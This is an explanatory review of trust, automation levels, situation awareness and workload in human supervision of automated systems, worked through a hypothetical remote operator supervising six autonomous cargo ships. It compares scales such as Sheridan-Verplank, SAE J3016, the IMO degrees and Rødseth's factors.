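# Trust and Levels of Automation in Evaluating Human Oversight of Autonomous Systems

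## Human supervision of automated systems and the role of trust

In human oversight, a person is assigned to monitor an automated system and intervene to reduce the risk it poses. Pilots do this while an autopilot flies, crews do it in nuclear control rooms, and shipping companies are preparing to have people ashore do it for ships with few or no crew aboard. The law requires a human supervisor in some of these fields. Whether that person can do the job is a question for human factors research, the applied science of how people work with technology. Evaluations of human supervisors use two ideas from this research, level of automation and trust. The level of automation is a rating, on one of several existing scales, of how much of a task the machine does and how much control over decisions the person keeps. Trust is an operator's attitude that a system will help achieve the operator's goals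 in an uncertain situation.

In a hypothetical case, an operator in a control room ashore, called a remote operations centre, watches six cargo ships. Each is a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), meaning a ship that can, to some degree, operate without human interaction. Software on board uses radar, cameras and the positions that other vessels broadcast to work out whether anything is on a collision course, then chooses a change of course or speed and carries it out. The operator sees all six ships on a chart, receives alarms, and can take over steering any ship, though on most watches she steers none. One evening, one of the ships approaches a fleet of small wooden fishing boats that broadcast no position and return a weak radar echo. The software misses one of the boats, and the operator has about ten minutes to intervene.

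### From steering to watching

Engineers call the shore operator's arrangement supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine carries out the task. In his 1992 book *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*, Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from what happened. The shore operator plans the voyage, then teaches the machine by entering the route and, for example, the minimum distance to keep from other vessels. She then spends hours monitoring and perhaps two minutes a week intervening.

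During those same hours, an officer on the bridge of an ordinary ship looks out, takes a bearing, orders a little helm and sees how the ship responds. He learns something about the vessel and the sea from each act. The shore operator gets very little of this information, and no motion or engine noise either. In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See quote a worker from a computerised plant who used to judge his boiler by its sound, its smells and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable once he sat away from them. He still had figures on a screen, presumably more accurate ones, but he had lost cues that he had been using even though no one had listed them as part of the job.

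### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the standard account of what goes wrong when people supervise automated systems. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them, but designers also make errors, which surface later as operating problems. Designers can also remove operators only from the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job. On a remotely supervised ship, for example, avoiding a large tanker in open water is comparatively easy to automate, but guessing that a fishing skipper will turn suddenly to protect his nets is hard, so that part stays with the operator ashore.

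Bainbridge next argues that physical skills decay without use. An experienced process operator can change a setting with few actions, and the plant moves smoothly to its new level, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a year watching an automatic controller may have become a novice again, and he finds this out when he has to take over. At that point something is probably wrong with the plant and calls for unusual actions, so Bainbridge concludes that the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

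Knowledge decays in much the same way, since people retrieve best what they use often. She also worries that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors will not have. Knowledge of what the process is currently doing lasts only hours. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor who must act at once has had no time to do this and decides on minimal information. The shore operator is in this position with ship four if she has spent the last twenty minutes on ship two.

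Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance experiments as showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms must therefore detect rare faults, and somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. If it weighs more factors, and faster, no person can check its decisions in real time. At best the operator can judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and she may have little basis even for that.

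Bainbridge made the remedy depend on how fast the process moves and how easily it can stop. Shutdown should be automatic if it is simple and cheap, and only an automatic response will work if a failure develops within seconds. Manual action is workable if the plant can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A ship in open water often allows that time, but stopping in a busy strait does not make a ship safe. There, the ship is more like her example of an aircraft, which somebody has to stabilise because it cannot be switched off. She also warned that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is out of control, and she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". The missed fishing boat is far from an obvious failure, because the system cannot sound an alarm for a boat it has not detected.

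The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and some knowledge of real plants, and includes no original experiment. Its weakest step is probably the claim about vigilance. Lee and See report a 1989 study by Thackray and Touchstone in which people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost all its failures. In experiments in the 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that detection was worse when people had to do other tasks while monitoring highly reliable automation. They found the same when they used experienced pilots and made the faults infrequent. So "humanly impossible" is too strong as a general law, though it may be about right for someone supervising six ships.

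One of Bainbridge's remedies also has some experimental support. She proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that suggestion is "laughable", practise on a simulator. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants who resumed monitoring the engines for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting automation failures afterwards. A related irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

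### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Bainbridge explains why operators may be unable to step in. She says less about why some operators who could step in do not, or why others take control when they should not. Researchers turned to trust to explain these errors.

The word "trust" has caused considerable confusion. Lee and See collected definitions that treat it as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable and a way of behaving, and they chose to treat it as an attitude. They used a framework from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. The behaviour here is reliance, which means leaving the task to the system or following its advice. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect reliance, and researchers who call the behaviour itself "trust"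 cannot tell these causes apart.

Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, defined by how well it performs the task under given conditions. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, complains that people often confuse it with trust, and notes that some papers use the word for a subjective judgement. In his list of attributes, statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability and the ability to signal upcoming actions belong to the automation, while familiarity and dependence belong to the user.

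The shore operator's evening shows how each of the three can move while the other two stay put.

- Rain sets in and degrades the radar picture on ship four. Trustworthiness falls. The operator has not noticed, so she trusts the software as much as before and leaves it in control as before.
- At the change of shift a colleague tells her about a near miss on another company's ship. Her trust falls. Nothing about her own ships has changed, and with six of them to watch she has no practical way to steer one by hand, so her reliance stays where it was.
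- The company orders manual control through a certain strait. She takes over, and reliance on the software drops to nothing for an hour. She trusts it exactly as much as she did, and it is exactly as good.

The distinction between trust and reliance matters for measurement because trust is an attitude, which nobody can observe directly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, list behaviours that researchers commonly read as signs of trust, such as following the system's advice, delegating decisions to it and checking on it less. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, warn that such measures may capture only reliance unless researchers consider the situation carefully. Questionnaires are the obvious alternative, but they have difficulties of their own. Still, an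 evaluator who reports a count of takeovers as a measure of trust has not shown that trust explains them. The order to steer by hand through the strait, for example, would lead to a takeover regardless of trust in the system.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See adopt from earlier work by Lee and Neville Moray three grounds on which an operator can trust a system: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does. For example, an autonomous ship may have passed four hundred vessels at a safe distance. Process is how the automation works. The operator may know that the ship's software follows the collision regulations and be able to see why it turned to starboard. Purpose is why the designers built the automation and whether the current use is within what they intended. If they designed the software for merchant traffic, its purpose is a weak reason to trust it among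 fishing boats, however well it has performed elsewhere.

There is some evidence that performance and process affect trust separately. Dekarske and colleagues ran a browser game in which people searched a hidden grid for odd-looking circles alongside a software agent, which reported 20%, 50% or all of the ones it had found. An earlier analysis had shown that trust ratings were higher when the agent was more capable, and also when its search path was easy to read. The game had no stakes, so it shows that people respond to process as well as performance, but it is weak evidence of how strongly a ship's supervisor would. Process may also be the hardest of the three to supply. Sheridan wrote that it was essentially impossible to understand how automation built on large deep-learning networks reached a decision. Even if that is an overstatement, a supervisor would not have time to trace a network's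 reasoning in the ten minutes before a collision.

The grounds for trust do not have to develop in a fixed order. A new supervisor has the manufacturer's description of the system but no record of its performance, so trust can begin with purpose and later draw on performance too. In experiments by Bonnie Muir and Moray, people who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of trust based on that purpose.

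Lee and See describe how well an operator's trust fits a system in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between the operator's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Trust that exceeds what the system can do is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how sensitive trust is to differences in the system's performance. If the software handles 99 of 100 encounters safely in open water but 80 of 100 among fishing boats, an operator who trusts it almost equally in both places has poor resolution. Functional specificity means trusting individual parts of the system to different degrees, such as the radar tracking more than the camera. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as conditions change from moment to moment, such as when it starts to rain.

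The calibration of trust is hard to measure because a trust rating and a success rate have no common unit. Nobody knows whether "6 out of 7" is the correct amount of trust in a system that is right 95% of the time. It is much easier to test resolution and specificity by checking whether trust rises and falls with trustworthiness across conditions.

The laboratory results on functional specificity are fairly encouraging. A fault in one automatic controller did not lower people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. The same pattern of trust could mislead the shore operator, though, because her six ships run the same software. A failure on ship four should lower her trust in the other five too.

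Temporal specificity even has an equation. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant whose pump sometimes failed, and rate their trust on a ten-point scale. Dekarske and colleagues give the resulting model as

$$T_t = \phi_1 T_{t-1} + A_1 P_t + A_1\phi_2 P_{t-1} + A_2 F_t + A_2\phi_3 F_{t-1} + a_t$$

where $T$ is trust, $P$ is the plant's performance, $F$ marks a fault, $a$ is random variation and $t$ counts the trials. The important term is the first. Some fraction $\phi_1$ of the previous trial's trust carries over, so trust has inertia, and a single fault goes on depressing it after the repair. To take invented numbers, if $\phi_1$ is 0.8 and $\phi_3$ is zero, about half of the initial loss remains three trials later ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). The same inertia works in the other direction when a good system quietly gets worse. According to Lee and See, this kind of time-series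 analysis accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation. That is a lot for a psychological model, in a small artificial plant with few other influences on behaviour.

Operators also differ in how much they trust a system before they have seen it do anything. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 101 papers and 127 studies, according to Sheridan's summary, and distinguished three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is what a person brings regardless of the system, and it varies with factors such as age and culture. Situational trust depends on external circumstances, such as the task's difficulty and risk, and on the operator's state at the time, such as mood or self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what the operator had heard or seen beforehand and from what happens during use.

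Screening out people with a trusting disposition would be a mistake. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See report, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures when reliability was constant, while people who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust their trust better. Findings about situational trust may not carry over from one domain to another, such as from a cockpit to a ship. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, observed that earlier researchers had studied a variety of technologies and users but had not compared domains within a single study.

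### Misuse, disuse, complacency and automation bias

Poorly calibrated trust does harm only when it affects behaviour, and the usual terms for the harmful behaviours come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). They define use as an operator voluntarily turning automation on or off, misuse as overreliance on it, and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. They attribute disuse mostly to false alarms. When the dangerous condition is rare, even a good detector gives many more false warnings than true ones, and people start ignoring the warnings. Their fourth term, abuse, refers to designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. The operator is left with what Bainbridge called an arbitrary collection of tasks, but Parasuraman and Riley place the responsibility on designers and managers. If the company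 has one person supervise six ships because the software seems good enough, and she then misses the fishing boat, it is at least debatable whose error that was.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, misuse can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions, which later literature calls complacency and automation bias. Complacency is insufficient checking of automation because the operator assumes it is reliable. An operator who does not look at ship four's camera picture for half an hour because the software has always worked is complacent. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated aid's suggestions and discount other information, even correct information. It produces errors of commission, where the operator follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where the operator fails to act because the aid gave no prompt. An operator who looks at the camera picture, sees a small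 dark shape, and decides it must be a wave because the software has not marked it shows automation bias. The two overlap, and since both operators miss the same boat, only a record of where they looked would distinguish the two cases.

Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, note that researchers often find both misuse and disuse. Reducing one can easily increase the other. For example, warning operators that the software is fallible may reduce complacency somewhat but also cause needless takeovers. Work on newer systems uses the same vocabulary. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* identifies overreliance on AI and autonomous systems as the source of harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

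A serious objection to the word "complacency" is that even an operator who follows the best possible schedule of checks will miss some failures. An operator supervising six ships can look at only one at a time, and if one ship's software almost never fails, the best schedule may check that ship only rarely. Moray argued that operators may monitor in roughly this optimal way, balancing the attention a check takes against the chance of a failure. On this view, a missed failure by itself proves nothing about an operator's attitude, and the evaluator first has to work out how often she should have looked. The objection seems right, and it makes complacency considerably harder to demonstrate.

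### Situation awareness and workload

Whether the operator intervenes depends partly on trust. She must also know that something requires intervention and have the capacity to deal with it.

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In a model published in 1995, the American engineer Mica Endsley called these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. An operator can reach the first level without the others. For example, she may see a dot ahead of one of the ships she is supervising without understanding that it is a boat with its nets out, or that it will cross the bow in eight minutes.

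The best-known measure, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), is also Endsley's. The researcher runs a simulation, freezes it at moments the participant cannot predict, and blanks the screens. The participant answers questions about the situation at that moment, and then the simulation resumes. The shore operator, for example, might have to say where the vessel nearest ship four is, which of her ships must currently give way, and which will need her attention next. The researcher scores the answers against the simulator's record.

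A major strength of SAGAT is that it compares what people know with the truth, so it does not depend on how well informed they feel. However, it needs a simulator, because a real ship cannot be paused for questions, and the questions may teach participants what to pay attention to. It also tests what operators remember with the screens off, but a good operator might reasonably leave some details on the chart and remember only where to find them.

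Workload is how much a task demands of a person relative to what the person can give. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a rating scale that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After the task, participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100 (performance runs from good to poor, so that high always means more load). In the full version they then go through all 15 pairs of these six items and say which of the two contributed more to the workload. The number of times an item wins is its weight $w_i$, and with $r_i$ as the rating the overall score is

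$$\text{Workload} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

Many researchers drop the weights and take the plain average, which can change the score substantially. Suppose the operator rates mental demand at 80, time pressure at 60, effort at 50, frustration at 40, performance at 30 and physical demand at 5, with weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Her weighted score is 60, but her plain average is about 44, mostly because the plain average includes the low physical demand of a desk job.

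The larger problem in supervisory work is that a single rating at the end of a watch can combine three quiet hours with the ten frantic minutes that matter most. A low score is also ambiguous, since the operator may find the job comfortable or may have largely stopped doing it.

### Why an evaluation needs both level and trust

If a test team simulates the fishing-boat evening and the operator fails to prevent the collision, what the team can learn from her failure depends first on the level of automation. If the software needed her approval before each manoeuvre, she approved the plan that caused the collision. If it acted by itself and only informed her, she failed to notice the danger. Judging plans and noticing danger are different jobs, and the same person might be good at one and poor at the other.

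The level of automation does not explain why an operator failed to intervene. Two operators working at the same level, with the same screens, can behave differently because one thinks the software is nearly infallible around small boats and the other has seen it miss one. Trust helps explain that difference, as long as the evaluators have also checked whether the operator knew about the boat and had time to act. Without those checks, low situation awareness or overload will look like overtrust.

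The two concepts also affect each other, so a team cannot measure them on separate occasions and add up the results. Lee and See point out that when automation only gathers information, an operator can observe it without relying on it, by comparing its reports with the raw picture. When automation carries out actions, the operator can see how it performs only while it is in control. Once the shore operator takes control of ship four from the software, she cannot see whether the software would have avoided the next boat. If she has stopped trusting it, she also stops getting evidence that might change her mind, which may be one reason trust in such experiments did not fully recover after the automation improved.

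## Scales of automation levels and their limits

The best-known scale of automation levels comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report reviewing how people remotely control undersea vehicles to search for objects, recover them and work on them with mechanical arms. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and motors that a person controls remotely. No robots could yet do such work alone, so engineers wanted a computer to help with some of the work and the operator to do the planning. With one system then under development at MIT, an operator could teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt and put it in a box, save the routine, and run it again by pressing a button.

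Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels grade how far the computer takes over choosing an action and carrying it out:

1. The human does everything except the execution, which the computer takes over.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out options and suggests one, which the human can ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human decides whether to do it.
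5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if the human asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the human.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the human about it.

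Even level 1 involves a computer. The MIT operator who programs every movement of the arm and then presses the button is at level 1, because the machine only repeats what he planned. The machine does the same work at levels 7, 8 and 9, which differ only in what the person learns about it.

### Approval, veto and information

Levels 5, 6 and 7 are the important steps for a supervisor. Suppose ship four, the cargo ship in the fishing-boat example, meets a tanker. Its software picks a turn to starboard, which would clear the tanker but take the ship towards a wooden boat that the software has not detected. The operator ashore is busy with ship two.

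At level 5 the software needs her approval to turn, so while she is busy, ship four continues towards the tanker. Once she looks, she can refuse the turn if she notices the boat. At level 6 the turn goes ahead unless she vetoes it, so if she is busy, the ship avoids the tanker but endangers the boat. At level 7 the software turns the ship and then informs her. If the turn is a bad one, she can only order another while the ship is already swinging.

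There is a little evidence on how these arrangements differ in use. *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer* (Mansor, 2022) describes Rolls-Royce software that chooses which engines and generators a warship runs. In its three modes, the software waits for explicit approval, waits for a set period and goes ahead unless somebody vetoes the plan, or acts at once and only informs the crew. Current and former Royal Navy staff tried it on a simulated destroyer. They found its decisions mostly logical and its information clear when it only informed them, but found the information insufficient and hard to interpret quickly when they had to approve or veto a plan.

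All three modes used the same screen, apart from the extra buttons. There were too few users for statistical analysis, but the result makes sense. Someone who has to approve a plan needs more information than someone who is only told about it, because they need to know why it is better than the alternatives. A lower level of automation, which keeps the person more involved, may therefore need a better display, even though "lower level" suggests a simpler system.

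### Four stages, each with its own level

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) reprinted the ten levels but changed level 6. The 1978 wording had the computer inform the human in plenty of time, while the 2000 wording gave the human a restricted time to veto. For the shore operator, that could mean having twenty seconds instead of ten minutes. People cite both versions as "level 6".

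Their more important change was to add a second dimension. The ten levels are mostly about deciding and acting, and a machine can also take over the work that comes before a decision. They distinguished four stages of automation, modelled on the steps by which a person handles information:

- **Information acquisition**: the machine senses and registers data. At a low level it might point a camera where the operator asks, and at a high level it filters the data and shows her only part of it.
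- **Information analysis**: the machine works out what the data mean, for example by predicting how close two ships will pass.
- **Decision selection**: the machine proposes or chooses an action. The ten levels fit best here.
- **Action implementation**: the machine carries the action out, for example by moving the rudder.

Each stage has its own level of automation, and a system can be high on one and low on another. A ship's software could analyse the traffic without human help while an officer handles every manoeuvre. Alternatively, an officer could judge the traffic by eye and enter a new heading for the autopilot to steer.

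Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, used the model to classify software from the marine technology company Wärtsilä. The software takes in data on surrounding ships, predicts how close they will come if they hold their course and speed, and draws a suggested change of course or speed on the chart. Aylward and colleagues placed it in the first three stages. The navigator carries out the fourth by steering. This classification helps separate faults that would look alike in a test. If the software suggests a bad turn because a fishing boat sent no position, the weakness is in acquisition. If the boat was on the chart and then turned unexpectedly, the weakness is in analysis, and a better radar would not help.

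Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. A designer picks a stage and a provisional level, then considers the likely effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness, complacency and manual skill. If the effect looks bad, the designer changes the level and repeats the evaluation. The designer then applies secondary criteria, including how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision or action would do. For ship four's collision avoidance, a designer might at first choose level 7 for decisions because it keeps workload low across six ships, then worry that the operator will stop checking and lose practice at steering, and lower the level to 5. But the operator would then have to approve every manoeuvre on six ships, which increases her workload again.

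The model includes no rule for trading one of these effects against another. Parasuraman and colleagues describe it as an objective basis for such choices, which seems too strong. Two careful designers could apply the same criteria to the same ship and choose different levels of automation, though they would know where they disagreed.

### Ranking systems by degree of automation

Because there are four stages with several levels in each, it is no longer obvious which of two systems is more automated. To compare them, researchers use the degree of automation, a ranking that combines stage and level. Other things being equal, a system ranks higher if it has a higher level of automation within a stage, automates a later stage, or both.

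Many pairs of systems can be ranked by the stage they automate and the level of automation. Software that picks one manoeuvre for approval ranks above software that lists five, because it automates the same stage at a higher level. Software that proposes a manoeuvre ranks above software that only predicts collisions, because it automates a later stage.

It fails when stage and level pull in opposite directions. Suppose system A does a thorough analysis of the traffic, highlights every risk and proposes nothing. System B does a rough analysis and offers a short list of manoeuvres. A has the higher level at an earlier stage, and B the lower level at a later stage. One could try to settle it with a score,

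$$D = \ell + w s$$

where $\ell$ is the level (1 for low, 2 for high), $s$ is the number of the latest stage the system reaches, and $w$ is how many steps of level one step of stage is worth. System A scores $2 + 2w$ and system B scores $1 + 3w$. If $w$ is 0.5, A wins by 3 to 2.5. If $w$ is 2, B wins by 7 to 6. Nobody has measured $w$, and there may be nothing to measure, so the honest answer is that A and B have no order.

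Experimenters can avoid such pairs by choosing their conditions, but a shipowner comparing two products cannot. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart systems are, so the third-ranked system in one experiment may be far less automated than the second-ranked system in another. Laboratory and simulator studies address the separate question of whether a higher degree of automation predicts worse performance after a failure.

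### The scales used for cars and ships

Standards bodies and regulators mostly use shorter scales. The scale usually used for road vehicles is J3016, from the engineering standards organisation SAE International, which grades a driving feature by how much of the driving it does and who has to step in at its limits. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or momentary help. At level 1 the system either steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver keeps watching the road. A level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as on motorways in dry weather, which SAE calls the operational design domain. The driver may stop watching the road but must take over when prompted. A level 4 system is also limited to its operational design domain, but it can bring the car to a safe state without the driver. A level 5 system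 has no such restriction on where or when it can drive.

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 matters a great deal when testing a supervisor, and people often blur it. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) describes level 3 as automation in control with the driver monitoring. Under J3016, continuous monitoring belongs to level 2. At level 3 the driver can read a book, and the difficulty is getting the driver to resume control.

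Frizell and Weir's criticism still holds after the correction. Like Bainbridge, they object that the person has to take over unprepared just when the situation is hardest. They want car designers to go straight from level 2 to level 4, where the car hands over at a planned point such as a motorway exit. On a warship they would also avoid level 4 where possible, because battle damage forces unplanned handovers.

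Frizell and Weir adapt the scale to ships by replacing the driving task with whatever task the operator has and grading each part of the ship separately. They also show how a risky arrangement can arise unnoticed. If a designer automates two jobs that two people used to do, then cuts one post by having the remaining person watch both, the ship has a monitoring job that nobody set out to create. Other bodies have made their own scales. The commission that regulates navigation on the Rhine has six levels modelled on SAE's, the classification society Lloyd's Register has seven, and its competitor DNV has five for navigation.

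The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sorted MASS into four degrees when it checked which of its existing rules such ships would fall foul of. (The MASS Code, its set of rules for these ships, is a separate matter.)

- **Degree 1**: seafarers aboard operate the ship. Some operations may be automated and at times unsupervised, but the seafarers are ready to take control.
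- **Degree 2**: people elsewhere control the ship, and seafarers are aboard.
- **Degree 3**: people elsewhere control the ship, and nobody is aboard.
- **Degree 4**: the ship's own system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

A higher degree does not necessarily mean more automation. Aylward and colleagues describe degrees 2 and 3 as successive steps towards more automation and less human interaction, which is an easy mistake to make with a numbered scale. A barge with nobody aboard that a person ashore steers by joystick is at degree 3, even if it has no automation beyond the radio link. A ship whose software avoids other traffic unaided for hours while an officer does paperwork next to the controls is far more automated, but it is at degree 1.

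The IMO degrees use one number for both how much the machine does and where the crew is. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) object to this in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, arguing that the crew's location affects how long a person needs to respond but is not part of what makes a ship autonomous. Location probably affects a supervisor in other ways too, since an officer aboard can feel the ship move and look out of the window, which is another reason to record it separately from how much the machine does.

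### Rødseth's separate factors

In a paper for Lee and Rødseth's *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2018), Ørnulf Jan Rødseth of SINTEF Ocean proposed separating them by describing a ship in terms of three factors.

Operations complexity covers what the ship has to handle. Rødseth shows why it matters with the example of a thermostat, which needs no human help but has a very simple job. For ships, he adapts SAE's operational design domain to cover conditions including the waters, traffic, weather, communications and port facilities. His version also separates the tasks only a human can do from those the automation can do, and lists what happens when the ship leaves its intended conditions, which as a last resort might mean dropping anchor or shutting down propulsion.

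The degree of automation in Rødseth's scheme (his own scale, with no connection to the ranking of stages and levels) depends on how far a person needs to be at the controls:

- **DA0**: the operator is always at the controls and aware of the situation.
- **DA1**: the ship does some things automatically, such as crossing a fjord, and the operator judges how long it is safe to be away.
- **DA2**: the automation does more, but its limits are undefined, so the operator still has to judge.
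- **DA3**: the automation has defined limits, detects when it is about to exceed them, and alerts the operator in time.
- **DA4**: nobody has to be at the controls at any time.

The code for operator presence uses L for people on the ship and R for people in a remote centre. Each letter is followed by a number: 0 for nobody, 1 for on call, 2 for at the controls but not steering, and 3 for actively in control. A star marks who is in charge. For example, L0R2\* describes an uncrewed ship with a shore operator who watches and can take over.

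Rødseth advises against DA2 in most cases. It looks like progress from DA1, but neither the operator nor the system knows when it will need help, so somebody still has to be ready at short notice and the owner saves little on crew. He prefers DA3, which he calls constrained autonomy. Rødseth and Wennersberg later wrote its condition as

$$T_{DL} > T_{MR}$$

where $T_{DL}$ is how far ahead the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator, and $T_{MR}$ is the longest the operator may need to understand the situation and take over. If the crew are asleep aboard, $T_{MR}$ might be 20 minutes, and the ship needs a correspondingly long view ahead. For an operator ashore they think less than a minute is very likely enough. They base this partly on driving experiments in which seven seconds may have been enough, and they assume a control room where each operator has no more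 than six ships and colleagues take over the complicated incidents. A minute seems optimistic for someone who has been looking at ship two.

The inequality is nevertheless useful to a test team because they can measure $T_{MR}$, though $T_{DL}$ is harder to establish. Ship four cannot warn the operator about a fishing boat it has not detected, so the designer must base its limits on something it can detect, such as heavy rain or a known fishing ground. Rødseth admits that it is unclear how easy such limits are to find. He expects constrained autonomy to reduce the usual problems people have when supervising machines, but says he and his team had not studied whether it does.

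### One ship under every scale

Ship four shows how far the scales disagree. It has nobody aboard, and the shore operator supervises three of its functions.

In collision avoidance, the software chooses a manoeuvre, carries it out and informs the remote operator. It does not detect when a situation is beyond its capabilities. In engine control, the software chooses which generators run and makes the change after five minutes unless she vetoes it. It alerts her early enough to respond if a temperature or pressure approaches a set limit. In docking, she steers the ship herself by remote control, while the software shows the distance to the quay and suggests a speed that she can ignore.

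| Scale | Collision avoidance | Engine control | Docking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, levels 1 to 10 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, four stages | High at all four | High, but medium for decisions | High for acquisition, low for analysis and decisions, none for action |
| Degree of automation (ranking) | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
| SAE J3016, levels 0 to 5, by analogy | 2 or 3 | Does not apply | 0 |
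| Frizell and Weir, levels 0 to 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| IMO, degrees 1 to 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Rødseth, DA0 to DA4 | DA2 | DA3 | DA0 |
| Rødseth, operator presence | L0R2\* | L0R2\* | L0R3\* |

Collision avoidance ranks above engine control on Sheridan and Verplank's scale but below it on Rødseth's. Both rankings are valid because the scales measure different things. Sheridan and Verplank grade how much human approval a system needs, and the collision avoidance software needs none. Rødseth grades how safely operators can stop watching a system, and they can stop watching the engines because the engine control system will alert them when they are needed.

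The same function is a counterexample to Rødseth's proposed conversion between his degrees and the ten levels. He matched DA0 to levels 1 to 4, DA1 and DA2 to level 5, and DA4 to levels 7 to 10, reasoning that nobody needs the human from level 7 upwards. That is true if the designers gave the machine that much freedom because it could work without supervision. Ship four's software acts without asking but still needs watching, so it is at both level 7 and DA2. An evaluator would want to find this combination, but no single scale shows it.

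The SAE row gives "2 or 3" because the level depends on the operator's job description. Her position is that of a level 2 driver if she has to look for boats the software missed, and of a level 3 driver if she may do something else until an alarm sounds. The company may never have told her which applies. The IMO degree is also uncertain, because people ashore can control the ship, which suggests degree 3, but its software makes decisions by itself, which suggests degree 4. If the company put two sailors aboard to handle the ropes and take over in an emergency, the ship could drop to degree 2 with no change to its software. The ranking is the least secure row because it assumes that other things are equal, and these are three different jobs.

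### Objections to levels, and Kaber's defence

In 2013, a working group of the US aviation regulator, the FAA, reported that several airlines had at first rigidly defined levels of automation in a simple hierarchy, but concluded with experience that no such hierarchy existed. An airliner has an autopilot, a flight director that shows the pilot how to steer, an autothrottle that sets engine power, and a flight management system that works out the route. Pilots switch these on and off separately and in different combinations. Using only the autopilot, for example, is neither a higher nor a lower level of automation than using only the autothrottle. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

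A scale of automation levels can also lead to a bad remedy. Some airlines told confused pilots to switch off all the automation and fly by hand until they had sorted the problem out. The working group thought this might be too simple, because in some aircraft it could be better to disconnect the autopilot and leave the automatic thrust on. The finding rests on interviews, with no count of how many airlines changed their minds, but these airlines had used the levels in service, and few of the scale's defenders have.

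Jamieson and Skraaning report a similar case from oil drilling in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. At a workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said that an engineering group had discussed levels of automation over five or six meetings. It had looked at Sheridan and Verplank's scale and a later one by Endsley and Kaber, whose *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved. Chapman asked whether anybody in the room found the idea useful, and nobody did. When Jamieson checked that he had understood, Chapman told him that the idea was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation. This is an anecdote told by a critic of levels, but it concerns the engineers for whom researchers say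 they make these scales.

After reviewing many military studies of "levels of autonomy", the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Department of Defense abandon the levels. The board argued that one system can be at several levels at once, because a person may control some functions while the computer controls others, and that this division changes during a mission. Its more serious objection was that levels focus attention on the computer. Developers who treated the levels as a roadmap added functions to the machine and neglected how well it worked with its operator.

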